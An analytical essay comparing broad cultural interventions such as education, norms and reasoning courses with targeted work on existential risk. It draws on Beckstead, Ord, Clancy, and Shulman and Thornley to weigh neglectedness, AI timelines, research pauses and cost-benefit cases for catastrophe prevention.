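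People often confuse how broad a project is with how indirect it is. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* separates the number of routes by which a project could help (its breadth) from the number of steps along each route (its indirectness). Promoting peace could reduce existential risk by many routes, each with many steps. A bed net protects a sleeper from malaria by one short route. A campaign to make pathogen laboratories report their accidents has one main route with many steps, since staff have to trust a promise that they won't be punished for reporting, managers have to keep that promise, and someone has to act on the reports. Cultural work is therefore nearly always indirect, even when it isn't broad.

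### What someone in 1500 could have done

Suppose someone in 1500 reads a novel about a device like the telephone and decides to help future people communicate over long distances. Beckstead thinks this reader would waste time by sketching telephones, and would do better to become a teacher or fight political and religious threats to science, leaving the telephone to people who knew far more.

In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows almost nothing of modern economics, biology or computing. She would almost certainly have bet on the wrong issue, but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and fair institutions would still matter centuries later. The essayist Gwern Branwen, quoted on the EA Forum, describes an Englishman of 1500 who wants to save humanity from destruction and spends his life studying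 the Devil and the Apocalypse. He could instead have made a small but real contribution by working, investing or making scientific discoveries. He would have had trouble framing the problem since, as Moynihan told 80,000 Hours, almost nobody could then imagine nature wiping out humanity.

These stories are good evidence that a specific guess would have failed, but weaker evidence that broad work would have succeeded. In 1500, existential risk came almost entirely from nature and, on Ord's estimates, was far lower than it is today. The growth of knowledge since then has produced vaccines and telescopes, but also nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. People who promoted learning in 1500 did a great deal of good, but they probably helped to raise existential risk. Promoting peace looks safer, though its effects are hard to find. Campaigners founded peace societies in New York in 1815 and London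 in 1816, and the First World War still began a century later, though that century might have been worse without the societies.

Beckstead used the telephone story to discuss how people today might help their descendants reach infinitely good outcomes, if such things are possible, rather than to discuss extinction. He said the story depends on three conditions: later people will want the same thing, they will be much better at getting it, and nobody has an effective way to work on it directly now. Existential risk doesn't fit these conditions well. Later people may be better at preventing pandemics, but a pandemic could kill everyone first, and people can already work on vaccines. Tomasik also accepts that anyone who guesses the right specific problem can achieve a great deal.

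### Where an extra dollar goes furthest

In a reply summarized on the EA Forum, Ord argues that the historical argument's comparison with earlier centuries is misleading. Most of today's risk, he says, comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so people can now identify the main dangers and work on them. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted work.

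The amount already spent matters because each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a type of work removes a fixed share of the remaining existential risk. The table shows what another $10 million would then do. The figure for education, roughly $5 trillion a year worldwide, is real, but the other spending figures in the table are invented.

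| Kind of work | Present spending per year | Risk removed by doubling it | Risk removed by another $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted safety research | $100 million | 1% | 0.14% |
| Ordinary schooling | $5 trillion | 50% | 0.0002% |
| Reasoning courses for officials | $20 million | 0.1% | 0.06% |

Spending $10 million on schooling would reduce the risk only about 1/700 as much as spending it on the safety research, even on the very generous assumption that doubling schooling would halve the risk. The reasoning courses do much better. They are less tractable than the safety research, since doubling them achieves only a tenth as much, but they are more neglected, so $10 million expands them by a larger proportion. They would match the safety research if doubling them removed about 0.24% of the risk.

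Ord's argument is therefore a strong reason not to give more money to causes that everyone already supports, but it doesn't count against cultural work in general. Few funders pay for trials of reasoning courses, or for campaigns to change how laboratories treat people who report accidents. Ord also overlooks reformers who redirect existing money instead of adding more. If a $10 million campaign persuaded the world's schools to spend one ten-thousandth of their budgets on teaching good judgement, it would redirect $500 million a year. Such a campaign could easily fail, since Maxwell spent about fifty years trying to redirect universities and could see no effect.

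Beckstead himself moved towards targeted work. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, that broad causes are less neglected because they are popular. For example, everyone building a company wants some kind of economic growth. He had also been waiting for better-informed people to produce a "secret argument" that AI mattered less than it seemed, but never heard one. In his view, people should favour broad work if they think it's hopeless to plan for technologies that don't yet exist, and targeted work if they think they can anticipate some dangers and prepare for them.

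In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), the philosophers Greaves and Tarsney find it easier to predict the direction of broad work's effects than their size. Better-educated voters might demand better policies on pandemics, and better forecasts might show who is likely to build advanced AI first. But Greaves and Tarsney consider the case for such indirect work more speculative than the case for preventing extinction directly. The effects of most actions become harder to predict with time, whereas extinction is permanent, so anyone who prevents it can be confident that the benefit will last. A cultural change that prevented extinction would have the same lasting benefit, but more steps would have to succeed first.

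They also point out that a movement's strategy should depend on its goal. Transforming society's morals requires a very different approach from getting governments and philanthropists to move a modest share of their budgets, perhaps less than 2% of world income, towards reducing technological risks.

### Whether there is time

The worry that school reform will take too long is most serious for people who expect advanced AI soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, the researcher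 Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, though even he saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Under either forecast, primary school reform would reach almost none of the people who will help decide how to use such AI. A reasoning course for university students might help in time under Erdil's forecast, but would be unlikely to under Patel's.

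The choice between slow and fast projects depends on how likely the slow ones are to finish in time. Suppose a research team could cut the risk from AI by 1% within two years, while a change in education would cut it by 5% but take twenty. The education project is better only if there is more than a one in five chance that the critical period will come after 2046. That is easy to believe given Erdil's median, but hard to reconcile with Patel's forecast.

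Cultural work is sometimes quick, though. The young Saudi husbands changed their behaviour after learning a single figure about what other men thought, and the staff of one AI company could agree on a new norm in a few months. Treaties can also take decades. Diplomats finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and it has still not come into force. People who worry mainly about nuclear war or engineered viruses have less reason to hurry, unless AI worsens or removes those dangers.

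### Whether slowing down would help

Slower technological progress would give reformers more time, but the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could bring it about. In a 1955 essay, which the economist Matt Clancy quotes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), he argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that only an end to all technological progress would stop the harmful ones. He thought secrecy could keep them apart for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable now that transformative AI may be close.

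Scientists and governments have paused research for short periods. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers held off until a conference the following year produced safety rules. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some research that might have made influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause once it had a procedure for reviewing such projects. These cases suggest that a pause helps most when someone has a definite task to finish. Two extra years would be enough to set up a testing body that takes eighteen months, but would help little with a school reform that takes twenty years.

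Waiting also carries risk. In conversation with Ord, Fitch distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals, so people should leave that condition quickly. A transition risk comes from moving to something new, such as advanced AI, so people should make the move carefully.

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century. If safe AI would end that danger, waiting ten years longer for AI adds about a third of a percentage point of risk. His 1 in 10 estimate for AI combines a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. On this rough calculation, a ten-year delay would lower the total risk if the extra preparation reduced that 20% to less than about 19.7%. The required reduction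 is small, and it would still be fairly small if the pandemic risk were three times as high. But the calculation leaves out everyone who would die in those ten years from diseases that AI might have cured.

Getting agreement to pause is the greater difficulty. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that the developers who most underestimate the danger of an AI system are the most likely to release it. If only the careful developers pause, the others take the lead. A pause therefore needs much of the trust and coordination that it is supposed to give people time to build. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, prefers not to base a plan on such a contested position. He looks for work that would help, or at least do little harm, under many different views about AI, and then for the most neglected of that work.

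### When better thinking brings the danger closer

People who reason better may also do better science, and some of that science is dangerous. Clancy asks whether philanthropists should speed up science at all. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this against the danger that science will enable more people to engineer deadly viruses.

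If civilization were certain to survive, the benefits would outweigh the new dangers unless those dangers killed more than about 0.15% of humanity every year. That is about 12 million people, compared with the World Health Organization's estimate for COVID-19 of an average of about 7.5 million deaths a year in 2020 and 2021. Clancy thinks the best available forecasts are far below this threshold.

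Extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy relies on a tournament in which 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half experts on the risks, debated each other's forecasts, most of them for dozens of hours. Even after this, on Clancy's estimates, the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the experts are right, then in one version of the model nobody who values the future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare should want to speed up science. That includes even Thorstad's pessimist, who values the future at only four centuries. If the superforecasters are right, only someone who puts an extremely high value on the distant future should object to speeding it up. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The disagreement is also discouraging for anyone who hopes that better methods of discussion will settle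 such questions, since the participants had good methods and plenty of time.

Faster science might even reduce the risk of extinction, if it got humanity through the dangerous period sooner. Suppose that this period carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and that someone moves scientific progress forward by one year. The effect depends on which dates move:

- If the danger has already begun and science will end it, perhaps with better vaccines, the period becomes a year shorter and the risk falls by about 0.1 percentage points.
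- If the danger lies ahead and science controls both its beginning and its end, the whole period comes a year earlier but lasts as long as before.
- If science starts the danger but something else will end it, such as a treaty, the period becomes a year longer and the risk rises by about 0.1 points.

Speeding up science by a year reduces extinction risk overall only if the danger has already begun and science will end it. Even then, the lost year of preparation must add less than 0.1 points of risk. Clancy describes a version of the opposite case, in which AI companies develop the defences on their own schedule, so faster university research only makes the weapons arrive sooner.

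Wiblin thinks moral improvement is safer to promote than growth, because he finds it hard to see how more concern for others could do harm. Beckstead agreed, and said much the same about wisdom, forecasting and well-run bureaucracies. This seems too hopeful about bureaucracies, since a better-run Soviet biological weapons programme would have been more dangerous. Concern for others can also do harm when people are fanatically certain they are right. Tomasik, more carefully, wants progress on ethical and social questions to run ahead of purely technical progress. By that standard, a course for laboratory safety officers is more worthwhile than one that makes every biologist more productive.

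### A case that needs no new values

Shulman and Thornley, like Forethought, argue that self-interest alone would justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that American officials apply to road safety.

A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least five billion people. Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics, together with 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, give a combined risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

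Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
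2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and officials discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of this benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is based on judgement. If the other assumptions hold, the measures must reduce the risk by at least about 0.06 points to justify their $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point reduction is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

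The case for the pandemic measures is much firmer because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost.

They see a smaller role for changing people's values. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization would do little for most people alive today, so people won't fund them out of self-interest alone. If campaigners persuaded Americans to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Some people may be open to persuasion. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone.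 The figure was 50% among those asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

Shulman and Thornley believe that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on overwhelming concern for future generations. The second policy would also require taxes and cuts that voters would reject. Their argument means that reformers can ask for a great deal before changing anyone's values, though it doesn't show that values are unimportant.

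### Why governments have not acted

Shulman and Thornley offer several explanations for the neglect of global catastrophic risks. People find global catastrophes hard to imagine, and many know little about the risks. Anyone who works for a safer world bears much of the burden but receives a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians gain little by raising the subject.

Ignorance can't explain much of the neglect of pandemics. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans. Members of Congress had just lived through the pandemic when they considered spending $2.7 billion to prevent future ones, but they dropped the money from the final bill.

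Incentives explain underinvestment in disaster preparation better than ignorance does. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Even a politician who fully understood this would still have an electoral reason to favor relief.

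Existing rules don't correct this. Since the Reagan administration, American agencies have had to show that the benefits of major regulations outweigh the costs. Shulman and Thornley take this as a sign that governments would find their proposal familiar. But the requirement mostly stops agencies from issuing regulations that fail the test, and doesn't make Congress fund programmes that pass it.

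Culture matters here because voters create politicians' incentives. If voters expected every government to have a plan for the next pandemic, and punished those that didn't, politicians would have an electoral reason to prepare. This is a much smaller change than most moral advocates want. Voters would have to treat an unprepared government as they already treat one that lets a bridge collapse, but they could do so without loving distant generations or understanding probability.

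For AI, lack of knowledge is a better excuse, since experts disagree about both the size of the danger and how to reduce it. Pope Leo XIV nevertheless put more emphasis on institutions. In October 2026, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. It is fair to say this of principles such as human oversight of the use of force, which he also defended. But agreement on such principles doesn't settle how much risk of catastrophe a company may take in order to cure cancer sooner, and the members of an international body would have to decide that before they could enforce a limit.

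### What each approach needs from the others

The Soviet Union could violate the Biological Weapons Convention for two decades partly because the treaty provided no inspectors. Without an institution to check compliance, a norm may restrain only the people who would have behaved well anyway. An institution can fail just as badly without a supporting norm, for example when a laboratory has an excellent system for reporting accidents but its staff are afraid to use it.

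Technical safeguards have the same weakness. Suppose a monitoring system detects 90% of dangerous new viruses in wastewater, but the staff report only half of what they find because false alarms have ended careers. If the health ministry acts on 80% of reports, it acts on 36% of the viruses. Sensors that detected 99% would raise this to about 40%. If the staff instead felt safe enough to report 90% of what they found, it would rise to about 65%.

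Safeguards that work separately can make each other less valuable. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first figure, and a monitoring system would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. Cultural change is therefore likely to be most valuable where a good technical system depends on people who are afraid to use it, and less valuable as a separate safeguard when several others are already in place.

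Institutions can also create the norms they depend on. In 1975 American aviation regulators began collecting reports of safety problems from pilots and others, but soon recognized that people would hesitate to report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over the next year. It removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Aviation workers have since sent in more than a million reports. Pilots already valued safety because their own lives were at risk. The technician with the torn glove already cares about the people outside her laboratory, so a similar system might be enough to make her speak up. Whether her colleagues also reported problems would depend on how the first few people to do so were treated.
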